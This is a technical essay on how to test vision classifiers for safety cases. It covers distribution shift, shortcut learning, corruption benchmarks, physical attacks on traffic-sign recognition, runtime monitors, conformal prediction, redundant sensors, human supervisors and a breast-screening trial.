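The meaning of a label changes if the railway decides that plastic sheets count as obstacles after all. The images stay the same, but the old labels for plastic sheets are now wrong, and so are the test results that relied on them. Labels can also differ in meaning without anyone deciding that they should. In Zech and colleagues' data, people labelled the X-rays from Indiana University after reading the radiologists' reports, while two different programs extracted the labels for the other two hospital systems, so "pneumonia" may not have meant quite the same thing in all three.

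A network has no correct category for a new kind of object. After a city introduces hire scooters, for example, a car's network may classify one lying across its lane as a road marking. ETN-SAS cite research showing that networks tend to give confident answers even to unrecognisable images, so the next section covers separate monitors for unfamiliar images.

Finally, when a railway replaces a broken camera with a newer model, every image can change although nothing on the track has. The network may have come to depend on hidden features of the old camera, which is why Burton and colleagues list a change of lens or filter among the causes of poor performance. Changing medical scanners causes the same problem. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) describes a study that digitised the same tissue slides on different scanners.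 The networks' AUC stayed largely stable, but their calibration shifted. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so it depends only on the order of the scores. If a new scanner lowers every score slightly, the AUC doesn't change, but a hospital that flags scores above 0.5 will miss more cancers.

Moving a network to a new hospital can introduce several of these shifts at once, which makes it hard to tell which one caused a loss of accuracy.

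### Early results on photographs and field images

Accuracy can fall even when researchers carefully try to avoid any shift. For *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected a new ImageNet test set of 10,000 photographs by repeating the original procedure. They used the same photo-sharing website, chose pictures uploaded at around the same time, and gave paid workers the original labelling instructions. Accuracy fell by about 11 to 14 percentage points. The best network went from 82.9% to 72.2%, so its errors rose by more than 60%. They did the same for CIFAR-10, where the best network's accuracy fell only from 98.4% to 95.5% but its error rate nearly tripled. A safety case is about errors, so the CIFAR-10 result is the more alarming, despite the smaller drop in accuracy.

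Recht and colleagues concluded that accuracy fell because their new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate images, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly. If the drop had come from researchers tuning their networks to the old test images over the years, newer networks should have lost more accuracy than older ones. They lost slightly less, and the ranking of the networks hardly changed. Chance does not explain the drop either, since the sampling error was only about one point.

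Two teams that follow the same written instructions could therefore report quite different miss rates for the chemical train. They would probably agree on whether network A is better than network B, but they might not agree that A misses one obstacle in 10,000.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, a test set that applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs, including noise, blur, snow, fog and heavy compression, each at five levels of severity. ResNet-50 made 45% fewer errors than AlexNet, an earlier network, on clean images but only about 23% fewer on corrupted ones. Networks had hardly improved when measured by how much accuracy they lost on corrupted images compared with clean ones. Hendrycks and Dietterich also cite a study in which training on one type of blur didn't prepare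 a network for other types, so a railway's classifier trained on artificial fog may not cope with spray.

Software-made corruptions let researchers change one thing at a time, but robustness to them doesn't always carry over to real changes. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) therefore collects ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice. In one of them, a network that looks for tumours in tissue slides correctly classified 93.2% of new images from the hospitals that supplied its training data, but only 70.3% of images from a different hospital. Its accuracy at the different hospital also varied a lot between repeated training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 percentage points. A developer who retrains a network in the same way therefore can't assume that the new copy will handle images from a new source as well as the old one did.

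A drop like this can overstate the effect of the shift, because images from the new place may be harder. Koh and colleagues describe a network that finds heads of wheat in photographs of fields. Wheat grows more densely in some regions, and densely packed heads are difficult to count even for a network trained there. To account for this, they trained a second network on images from both the old and new regions, and tested both networks on images from the new regions. The second network scored 63.3% and the original 49.6%, so at least most of the 13.7-point gap came from the shift. The tumour experiment did not include a comparison like this.

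Koh and colleagues tried three training methods designed to resist shifts, and on most of the WILDS datasets none did better than ordinary training. However, they selected these datasets because accuracy dropped under the shift. They list others where it didn't, including one on recognising objects from cars in different locations. WILDS therefore shows that a real shift can cause a large loss of accuracy, but not how likely such a loss is for a railway.

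### Shortcut learning

A network learns a shortcut when it relies on something that merely accompanies the right answer in the training images, such as the background or a mark left by a scanner. Zech and colleagues trained a pneumonia classifier on X-rays from both Mount Sinai and the NIH. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. They found that ranking patients only by hospital, without using the X-rays, would give an AUC of 0.861 on the combined Mount Sinai and NIH test set, because pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai. A network can easily learn this shortcut, since one that they trained to recognise the hospital was right for more than 99.9% of the X-rays from each of the two.

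To test the explanation, they built artificial groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and varied only how common pneumonia was at each one. When the rate was the same at both hospitals, the classifier did about as well at Indiana as on its internal test. When the rates differed tenfold, it did better on the internal test but not at Indiana.

Much of the drop from 0.931 to 0.815 was probably not a loss of skill, because pooling the hospitals had inflated the first figure. The same classifier scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai's X-rays alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone, so it did no worse at Indiana than at either of those hospitals. The Indiana result is also imprecise, since only 39 X-rays there showed pneumonia. A classifier trained only at Mount Sinai did lose skill, falling from 0.802 there to 0.717 at the NIH. A shift can also occur within a single institution. Shenouda, Whitney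 and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 classifier on a second dataset from the institution that had supplied its training data, collected over a period that ran almost a year longer, and its AUC fell from 0.76 to 0.67.

Much larger networks still learn where an image came from. Pathology foundation models are networks trained on huge collections of tissue images so that they can be adapted to particular diagnoses. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) examined ten of them and found that all strongly represent the medical centre an image came from. When classifiers built on these models got a cancer type wrong, it was typically because the image resembled images of another type from the same centre. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), which summarises this work, adds that the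 centre could be predicted with 93–99% accuracy for nine of the ten models.

The chemical train's developers could accidentally create a shortcut. If staff stage most of the obstacles at one siding, the network may learn to report an obstacle whenever it detects the siding's fence, and it would still pass tests with obstacles staged there. Testing it on photographs of the empty siding, or of obstacles staged elsewhere, would expose the problem.

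### Whether larger models close the gap

Large models do much better on ImageNet-C than the networks of 2019, but Li and colleagues point out that this is weak evidence of robustness, because developers train these models on images from across the web, which already include plenty of blur, noise and fog. Learning from foggy images does make a classifier more useful in fog, but engineers can no longer use a good score on familiar corruptions to predict how the model will perform under an unfamiliar one.

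LAION-C, the replacement test, uses six artificial distortions that are rare even on the web. One rebuilds the photograph as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with small patches cut from other pictures. The networks choose among 16 categories, and 19 people did the same task in a laboratory, with 2.5 seconds to look at each image. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over five levels of distortion intensity.

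| Network or viewer | All six distortions | Light and dark checkerboard | Digital glitches | Pasted patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G, a very large image network | 67.5 | 97.2 | 70.8 | 53.4 |
| ViT-H, a large image network | 57.3 | 88.2 | 69.8 | 24.6 |
| Best human observer | 55.2 | 63.4 | 78.7 | 35.7 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 80.1 | 65.1 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2 | 84.4 | 46.2 | 38.1 |
| Average human observer | 47.0 | 53.1 | 71.0 | 29.1 |
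| ResNet-50 | 19.9 | 23.4 | 20.8 | 7.0 |

The large networks score far higher than ResNet-50, and the best of them beat the best person overall. Even so, ViT-H's accuracy falls by more than 40 percentage points from the 99.8% it reaches on undistorted images. Part of that drop occurs because Li and colleagues deliberately made the strongest distortions nearly impossible to classify. Some of it is avoidable, because retraining ViT-H on the same distortions raised its average accuracy to about 88%. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro both date from 2024, and later models may well do better.

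The comparison with people is less reassuring than it looks because the networks may not be recognising the objects themselves. At the highest intensity the pasted patches hide about 92% of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that networks which still answer correctly are using what remains of the background. A network that recognises boats by the water around them does well on such a test, but it may fail to recognise a boat that has slid off its trailer onto a level crossing. The networks' mistakes also agreed only weakly with people's, so an engineer can't guess by looking at images which ones a network will misclassify.

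Vision-language models raise a further difficulty because they can answer without using the image. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (2025) tested several of these models and people on questions about driving scenes. When the images were corrupted, people's accuracy dropped sharply while most of the models' barely changed. But the models also produced plausible answers when the images were completely black, so their stable accuracy did not show that they were robust to corruption. They could guess whether a vehicle was moving, for example, from the wording of the question, which mentioned the camera and the vehicle's position in the picture. A robustness test therefore needs a run without images, to show how much of the score depends on them.

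*VLM-RobustBench* (2026) was built because researchers had studied the robustness of vision-language models less systematically than that of ordinary image networks. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) concludes from that benchmark and earlier tests that the models' performance can be fragile when the input changes. In *Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Mammen, Mammen and colleagues (2026) measured accuracy and the reliability of the models' confidence on degraded driving images, and found that the effects differed between models, datasets and conditions. A method meant to help the models use visual information better improved some of them on some datasets. Results for one model are therefore a poor guide to another, and a developer who replaces the model has to repeat the experiment.

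In pathology, *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* compares 20 foundation models. Robustness scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, none of the models was fully robust, and those with more training data tended to score higher (a correlation of 0.69). Correcting both the images and the networks' internal values for differences between centres did not remove the drops in performance. By contrast, *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* found that neither model size nor the scale of training reliably predicted robustness. Both results can be right, since the first concerns medical centres and the second scanners. Together with LAION-C, they suggest that larger models and training sets reduce the drops in performance but do not eliminate them, so a larger model still needs to be tested on the new camera.

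### Attacks on signs and objects

People can also manipulate what the camera sees. Researchers have printed patterns that stop a network from detecting the road sign they are placed on (a hiding attack), and posters that make a network detect a sign that isn't there (an appearing attack). *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign recognition. In most other studies, researchers attacked networks they had trained themselves.

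In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested three published methods for hiding attacks on four recent car models from popular brands. They tried 30 combinations of method, sign, car and the research network used to design the pattern. The cars recognised every unaltered sign. Two combinations worked every time, both against the same car's stop-sign recognition, and the other 28 never worked. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for attacks on networks that the attacker had not studied.

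Wang and colleagues ran each combination only three times, at 5 mph on sunny afternoons. An attack that fails in all three runs could still have a success rate as high as 63%, at 95% confidence. They estimate that the results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but they tested one model from each brand and counted all of that brand's sales. The result for the car that the attack fooled is firmer, because it shows that a commercial product can be vulnerable to a method its makers could have read about.

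The success rate may be low partly because three of the four cars remember signs. After seeing a sign for about a second, they kept it in memory for at least a minute and discarded it only once they had driven past its position. A hiding attack therefore has to work at every moment when the car might detect the sign. If it has a 90% chance of working at each of ten independent moments, it has only a 35% chance of hiding the sign throughout. An appearing attack has to work only once, so a 10% chance at each moment gives it a 65% chance of success overall. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, the success rates of some published hiding attacks fell from a claimed 50–90% or so to 6.6% or less.

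Memory can't fully explain which cars resisted the attacks, though, because the car that was fooled has memory and the only car without it resisted every attack. On the chemical train, remembering obstacles would reduce misses, but a single false detection could then stop the train for longer.

### From a measured loss to a failure rate

Refuting a claim of robustness takes far less work than supporting one. Suppose the claim in the safety case is that the train's classifier misses at most one obstacle in 10,000 in fog, and staff stage ten different obstacles on foggy mornings. If the classifier misses three, the claim is refuted, because a network that met the limit would miss three or more in only about one in eight billion such tests.

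An experiment can also set an upper limit on the miss rate in a given condition. If the network had no misses in about 1,500 independent, representative encounters in fog, engineers could conclude with 95% confidence that its miss rate in fog is below 0.2%. To turn such results into a failure rate in service, they have to weight the miss rate in each condition by how often that condition occurs, as in the earlier calculation for day and night.

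Suppose the classifier misses 0.005% of obstacles in clear weather and 0.2% in fog. Its overall miss rate meets the limit of $10^{-4}$ if fog accounts for no more than about 2.6% of encounters. If nobody knows the share, the experiment shows only that the miss rate is between 0.005% and 0.2%, and the upper figure is 20 times the limit. Weather records help, but they show the number of foggy hours rather than encounters, and people may stray onto the line more often when they can't see it.

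Hendrycks and Dietterich include how often each corruption occurs in their definition of robustness to corruption, but their benchmark score gives all 15 corruptions equal weight. Frost therefore counts as much as fog, even for a camera with a heated lens. Attacks have no natural frequency because the attacker chooses when and where to act, so a railway can't estimate from past encounters how often they will happen.

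The weighted average must also include the conditions that nobody thought to test. If these make up one encounter in 1,000, the experiments can't rule out that the network misses all of them, and those misses alone would put the miss rate at ten times the limit.

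## Tests of runtime monitors and second channels

A classifier that misses one obstacle in 100 can still be part of an acceptably safe train if something else catches most of its misses. That could be a runtime monitor, a separate function that watches the classifier and signals when the train should not trust its output, so that the train slows down or stops. It could also be a second channel, such as a radar or a person, that can apply the brakes independently. If the classifier misses a fraction $p$ of obstacles and the safeguard catches a fraction $c$ of those misses in time, the fraction that gets through is

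$$p\,(1 - c).$$

Getting from $p = 10^{-2}$ to the chemical train's limit of $10^{-4}$ requires $c = 0.99$. Many published tests of monitors measure something other than $c$, usually how well the monitor recognises unfamiliar images.

### How a monitor judges an output

The simplest monitor rejects an output when the highest softmax score falls below a threshold. Softmax discards the overall size of the raw scores, so some monitors instead use an "energy" score, the logarithm of $\sum_j e^{z_j}$. The energy score is 5.07 for the earlier raw scores of 5, 2 and 1, but −4.93 for −5, −8 and −9, even though both sets give the same softmax scores.

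A threshold of 0.8 is unreliable if the network is overconfident. Developers can often correct this by dividing every raw score by a constant chosen on held-out images. For example, dividing scores of 5, 2 and 1 by two lowers the top softmax score from 0.94 to 0.74 and leaves the winning category unchanged. The correction works best on images like the held-out ones. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, cite an experiment with artificial fog in which recalibration cut a detector's calibration error from 18.5 to 10.0, but the fog still made its bounding boxes less accurate.

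An ensemble is a group of networks that developers train separately for the same task. If the networks disagree about an image, the system treats the output as doubtful. Using several networks multiplies the computation required, and the check fails when they have all learned the same shortcut and give the same wrong answer.

Other monitors measure how far an image is from the training images. They use the network's internal values $h$ for the image (its features) and compare them with the average $\mu$ for the predicted category. The Mahalanobis distance

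$$d = \sqrt{(h - \mu)^{\mathsf T}\, \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu)}$$

also accounts for how widely the training features spread in each direction, through their covariance matrix $\Sigma$. A deviation of 3 is suspicious in a direction where the features rarely vary by more than 1, but ordinary where they often vary by 10.

A one-class classifier learns a boundary around familiar data and rejects everything outside it. ETN-SAS describe three common kinds. A one-class support vector machine fits a sphere around the training data. An isolation forest splits the data at random and counts the splits needed to separate a point from the rest; unusual points need fewer. The local outlier factor compares the density of data around a point with the density around its neighbours. With any of these methods, developers have to decide which training images count as normal. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022),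 in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, left out the training images that the network misclassified. Averaged over 54 tests, the share of errors that one monitor caught rose from 75% to 77%, with negligible loss of precision.

Some monitors check whether outputs are consistent with one another. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a system that calculates an aircraft's position from points on a runway located by a neural network. The system rejects faulty outputs using a check adapted from satellite navigation, where receivers test whether redundant signals agree.

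A monitor can also track the surroundings instead of the network. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025), in *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, use hazard analysis and fault trees to identify conditions that affect a self-parking car, such as fog, rain and illumination. A probabilistic model then combines current measurements of these conditions with uncertainty about the network and its data. They refine the limits of the operational design domain with rules learned from simulations. One rule accepts a low sun angle when the vehicle's lighting is below about 60 lux and rejects it above that, which may reflect glare or an accident of the simulations.

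A monitor that examines an object detector's boxes can't catch an object for which the detector drew no box. A landing system can treat the lack of a runway box as suspicious, but a railway system can't do the same for obstacles, because images of the track normally contain none.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single category with a set of categories and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. Suppose a railway has 999 labelled images that it did not use for training. For each, engineers calculate how badly the network did, for instance as one minus the softmax score of the correct category. They sort the 999 results and, for a permitted error rate $\alpha$ of 0.1, take the 900th smallest. If that is 0.7, the system in service outputs every category with a score of at least 0.3. The guarantee is

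$$\Pr(\text{true label in set}) \ge 1 - \alpha.$$

The proof holds for any network, provided that the new image and the 999 calibration images are exchangeable, which means that every order of the 1,000 images is equally probable. The new image is then equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so it has a 90% chance of being among the best 900. If the output is {person, animal}, the train can brake without determining which it is.

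The guarantee holds on average over all images. If one image in 1,000 shows a person, a system can leave "person" out of the set for all of those images and still be right 99.9% of the time. The guarantee also fails for a mattress if no category fits it, because there is no true label to include.

The average is also over repeated calibrations, which matters at very low error rates. For $\alpha = 10^{-4}$, engineers need at least 9,999 calibration encounters. If they use exactly that many, so that the threshold just admits the worst of them, there is a 37% chance that the true miss rate exceeds $10^{-4}$. Reducing that chance to 5% requires about 30,000 encounters, as many as an ordinary test requires.

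Andéol, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control*, applied the method to French railway signals. They took 3,414 images from videos of 41 lines, calibrated pretrained detectors on 1,914 of them and tested on the other 1,500. The method enlarges each predicted box and aims to contain the whole signal at least 90% of the time ($\alpha = 0.1$). With a detector called DiffusionDet, boxes with sides about 1.5 times as long contained 92% of the signals it had found. The guarantee does not cover signals the detector missed, so a detector could do well by reporting only a few easy ones.

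When Andéol and colleagues included missed signals, two of their three pretrained detectors could not meet the 10% limit at any box size, because there is nothing to enlarge when a detector draws no box on an image. The third, DiffusionDet, met the limit, but under the strictest rule its boxes became nearly ten times as wide and as tall, which made them useless in practice. Under a looser rule, which required boxes to cover at least 90% of the signals' area on average, the sides grew by a factor of about 1.6.

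Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP*, set $\alpha = 0.3$ for boxes around runways, so their guarantee permits three boxes in ten to cut off part of the runway. The enlarged boxes met this guarantee, containing the whole runway in 73.9–77.1% of cases, with an average margin of 7 to 12 pixels per side. A box that cuts off the runway's corners is still a failure, because the next stage of the landing system needs to find them.

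Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, extended the guarantee to two successive steps. Their method first calibrates the detector's score threshold, so that the guarantee accounts for missed objects, and then calibrates the boxes. Taylor and colleagues used the first step to test what happens when exchangeability fails. They allowed a detector to miss 20% of objects and calibrated its threshold on clear days. At night it missed 28% to 36%. Separate night thresholds restored the 20% limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. On a smaller set of images in fog, rain, snow and sand, separate thresholds gave only 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image, whereas with a single threshold for all weather the detector missed 25% of objects in fog.

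The system must identify the weather to choose the right threshold, and the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not detect fog. Calibrating for each condition is still the right response to the failure at night. But the night results suggest that it would give a railway more false alarms, and 20% of objects per image is far higher than one encounter in 10,000.

### Easy and hard unfamiliar images

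Researchers test monitors for unfamiliar images by mixing the network's ordinary test images with images from another collection. They usually report the AUC, which here measures how well the monitor's scores separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%. The result depends heavily on which other collection they use. "Far" collections look quite different from the training images. For example, a far collection for a network trained on photographs of animals and vehicles might be handwritten digits. "Near" collections contain new categories that resemble the training categories.

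The table compares the two for three methods. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* (2025) scores an image by how much it would have to change before the network changed its answer. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) uses a model trained on images and text to compare each image with words for things outside the known categories. The results for a plain softmax threshold come from *AOE* (2026).

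| Source | Familiar images | Hard collection | AUC | Easy collection | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Counterfactual Distance* | ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard | 80.6% | OpenImage-O | 99.6% |
| *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* | ImageNet | NINCO | 84.2% | Textures | 96.7% |
| *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 84.2% | MNIST digits | 99.97% |
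| *AOE*, softmax threshold | CIFAR-10 | Average of near sets | 88.0% | Average of far sets | 90.7% |
| *AOE*, softmax threshold | CIFAR-100 | Average of near sets | 80.3% | Average of far sets | 77.8% |

The newer methods reach AUCs close to 100% on some easy collections but only the low 80s on the hard ones. An AUC of 84% still allows many errors. If engineers set the threshold so that the method in the second row correctly identifies 95% of one group (familiar or unfamiliar images), it misidentifies 61% of the other group on NINCO, compared with 18% on Textures.

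A change that improves a monitor's results on images very different from its training data can worsen its results on similar ones. *Attraction-Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) adds the distance from the centre of each category to a softmax score. This brought large gains on far collections, especially Textures, but a consistent loss on SSB-hard. An average over all the collections could therefore improve while the monitor got worse at the hard cases. On a railway, a hard case might be an unfamiliar piece of maintenance equipment that resembles a signal post.

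### Counting the errors caught

A monitor that recognises every unfamiliar image can still let dangerous errors through, because networks also misclassify familiar images. Guérin and colleagues used the known source of each image to simulate a perfect detector of unfamiliar images, and counted how many of the network's errors it would catch. In most tests where the unfamiliar images came from new categories, it missed more than 7% of the errors. It did worse when the unfamiliar images were blurred or otherwise altered versions of familiar ones, and in those tests it also rejected many images the network had classified correctly. Six real monitors ranked differently by errors caught than by unfamiliar images caught.

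The 7% probably makes such a detector look better than it would in use, because these tests contain a much larger share of unfamiliar images than most systems would receive. If one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar and the network gets all of those wrong, along with 1% of the familiar ones, about 91% of its errors are on familiar images. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would then catch only the other 9%.

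Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, measured how well monitors caught a runway detector's errors. The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways, none of which appeared in training. A detection counted as correct only if its box was accurate, and by that standard the detector was wrong on 20.2% of images. One monitor checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the limits for a normal approach. Another rejected images with unusual brightness, saturation, entropy or number of edges. A third compared the network's internal values for each box with the ranges recorded for correct detections. The measures come from *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022), except for the last column, which follows from the others.

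| Monitor | Errors caught | Errors let through | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Position and attitude | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| Internal values | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

The first three columns of figures are shares of all images, and the last is a share of the accepted ones. Together the monitors caught about half of the errors, but they also rejected 41% of the images. They caught errors on 9.7% of all images, and rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught errors on 8.2%. The outputs the system accepted were wrong 17.7% of the time, hardly less than without any monitor. Dario and colleagues conclude that the three monitors complement each other, because their gains nearly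 add up. This is weak evidence, since three monitors that rejected images at random would show much the same pattern. Only the monitor of internal values clearly did better than chance.

The monitor of image properties was more useful on images that the team had deliberately degraded. Under moderate defocus blur it rejected every image, including the 42% that were errors. In the heaviest fog it caught nearly all the errors, but 70% of the outputs it rejected were correct. Under moderate frosted-glass blur it caught only about one error in six. It worked roughly like a switch that turns the detector off for certain kinds of bad image, which can be useful if the aircraft has another way to land. Dario and colleagues judge that the monitors reject too many correct outputs for use in safety-critical systems.

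The choice of threshold also makes such tests optimistic. Guérin and colleagues gave most of their monitors the threshold that worked best on the test, but a railway has to choose one before it knows which errors will occur. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) studies that choice, and also evaluates a monitor by whether it rejects wrong outputs and accepts right ones.

### False alarms and safe fallbacks

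Suppose a monitor flags 95% of unfamiliar images and 5% of familiar ones, and one image in 1,000 is unfamiliar. Out of a million images, it flags 950 of the 1,000 unfamiliar ones and 49,950 of the 999,000 familiar ones. Only 950 of its 50,900 alarms, or 1.9%, are correct. For half of them to be correct, the monitor would have to flag fewer than one in 1,000 familiar images.

A camera that takes 30 images a second would set off about 1.5 false alarms every second. Engineers can program the train to react only when the monitor flags many images in a row. This removes isolated false alarms, but not those with a lasting cause, such as a wet lens. It also delays the response to a real obstacle.

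Stopping can itself be dangerous. A train that halts in a smoke-filled tunnel exposes its crew to the smoke, and a car that stops in the fast lane may be hit from behind. An aircraft on approach can't stop at all. Its fallback is to climb away and try again, which uses fuel and may be impossible if the warning comes too late. Suppose that one unplanned stop in 100,000 causes a fatal accident and that the chemical train makes one false stop every 100 hours. The rate of such accidents is

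$$10^{-2} \times 10^{-5} = 10^{-7} \text{ per hour},$$

which equals the whole tolerable rate of collisions from misses. The safety case therefore needs a limit on false stops as well as on misses.

A graded fallback reduces this problem. The train might slow down at the first warning, rely on the radar for a while, and stop only at a place that the railway has approved for it. Slowing down greatly shortens the stopping distance, which grows with the square of speed. A train that brakes at 0.5 m/s² needs about 770 metres to stop from 100 km/h but only about 190 metres from 50 km/h. At the lower speed, the camera therefore has to recognise obstacles at only a quarter of the distance, where they are larger in the image. Engineers still have to test the network and the monitor again at that speed before they can claim a particular miss rate.

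Taylor and colleagues propose a rule that makes the exchange between misses and false alarms explicit. Let $\lambda$ be the number of false alarms that the operator would accept to avoid one miss, and let $q$ be the calibrated probability that a detected object is real. Ignoring the object has an expected cost of $\lambda q$ and reporting it costs $1 - q$, so the system should report it when

$$q \ge \frac{1}{1 + \lambda}.$$

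With $\lambda = 99$, the rule reports any proposed object with at least a 1% chance of being real. The rule is sound if $q$ is calibrated for the current conditions. It can't report an object that the detector never proposed.

### Two channels that share misses

Suppose the train has two channels and each misses one encounter in 100. If their misses are independent, both miss the same obstacle in $10^{-2} \times 10^{-2} = 10^{-4}$ of encounters, which meets the limit. If the second channel also misses a tenth of the obstacles that the first one misses, the joint rate is $10^{-2} \times 0.1 = 10^{-3}$, ten times the limit. The correlation between the two channels' misses is then

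$$\frac{0.001 - 0.01^2}{0.01 \times 0.99} \approx 0.09.$$

In most fields a correlation of 0.09 would count as negligible. Here, even 0.01 doubles the joint miss rate.

Two networks that use the same camera are unlikely to be independent enough. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) found that the errors of simple networks processing data from one sensor were generally too correlated for redundancy to solve the testing problem. Zouzou and colleagues found no clear correlation between the accuracy of the boxes from their two runway detectors. However, both detectors found nearly every runway, so this result concerns how well the boxes fitted. Detectors with uncorrelated box accuracy could still miss the same objects, such as a person in the dark.

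Cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and radar fail for more varied reasons. Low sun can blind a camera without affecting a radar. The 2021 study says its measurements don't carry over directly to such different sensors, but it warns against assuming their errors are independent. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains how different sensors can still fail together. A software fault can freeze or delay the data before the system combines them. A calibration fault can put objects in the wrong place while every sensor seems to be working, so that a lorry on the train's track seems to be on the next one. A camera and a radar can also both miss the same obstacle, such as a mattress that resembles nothing in the camera's training images and reflects little of the radar's signal.

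None of this provides a correlation figure that a railway could put in its safety case, so the railway has to measure how the radar performs on the obstacles that its own classifier misses. To show with 95% confidence that the radar fails on at most 1% of them, engineers need about 300 classifier misses with no radar failures. If the classifier misses one encounter in 100, they have to record about 30,000 encounters, as many as they would need to test a single channel against the $10^{-4}$ limit. The earlier figure of 300 encounters for a classifier with a good radar applies only after engineers have shown that the radar is good.

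Engineers can collect misses faster by staging encounters that the classifier often gets wrong. If it misses one in five of these, 1,500 staged encounters produce 300 misses. The radar's measured failure rate then applies only to that kind of miss, such as dummies in dark coats at dusk, and may be much higher for mattresses. A second channel can still report an obstacle that leaves no sign in the classifier's output, which a monitor that examines only that output cannot do.

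### A person as the second channel

Railways could also ask a person to watch the track, on board or by video link, and to brake when the classifier misses something. People can recognise a mattress on the track without special training. But they have some of the same weaknesses as the camera, particularly in fog and darkness, and a dirty lens also obscures the view of a remote supervisor who relies on the same camera.

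Supervisors would almost never have to act. The chemical train meets an obstacle once in 1,000 hours, and a classifier that misses one in 100 leaves one obstacle for the supervisor every 100,000 hours. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year would face one every 50 years. People are poor at watching for rare events. In experiments that the psychologist Norman Mackworth published in 1948, volunteers watched a pointer move around a dial for two hours and reported its occasional double jumps. They missed noticeably more of them after the first half hour, even though the jumps came several times an hour.

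A railway could have one supervisor watch ten trains, which would raise the expected number of interventions to one every five years but divide the supervisor's attention. It could instead alert the supervisor only when a monitor flags an image, but the supervisor would then miss anything the monitor missed, and with the figures above, 98% of the alerts would be false. Time is short in either case. If a train needs 20 seconds to stop, a supervisor who takes 10 seconds to understand the picture leaves only 10 seconds of a 20-second encounter for braking.

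Engineers can measure how often supervisors miss obstacles by inserting recorded obstacles into their video without affecting the train. With ten supervisors and one inserted obstacle per shift, 300 trials take 30 working days. If the railway stops inserting obstacles after the test, the measured miss rate no longer applies, because the regular practice may have kept the supervisors alert. The insertions would have to continue for as long as the safety case relies on supervisors as a safeguard.

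## Trials, service records and accident investigations

Records of real use come from the operational profile itself, which staged and simulated encounters only imitate. A railway that has run trains on a line for ten years can use its records to estimate how often people stray onto the line at dusk. But field records are mostly of outcomes, such as cancers or collisions, which also depend on the software around the classifier and on the people who use it.

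### Breast screening in Sweden

In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard reading or to reading with Transpara, a commercial image classifier. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, Transpara assigned mammograms with a low or intermediate risk score to one radiologist and those with a high score to two. It also gave the radiologists decision support. At least one radiologist therefore read every mammogram in both groups.

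Women were assigned to the two groups at random, so a clear difference in results must come from how the mammograms were read. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and cut the radiologists' reading by 44%. It took a very large trial to establish this difference. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports interim figures for the first 80,033 women of 6.1 per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without it, a gap that narrowly missed statistical significance.

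Screening finds some cancers that would never have caused harm, so more detections don't prove that fewer dangerous cancers are missed. The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more, and it narrowly did.

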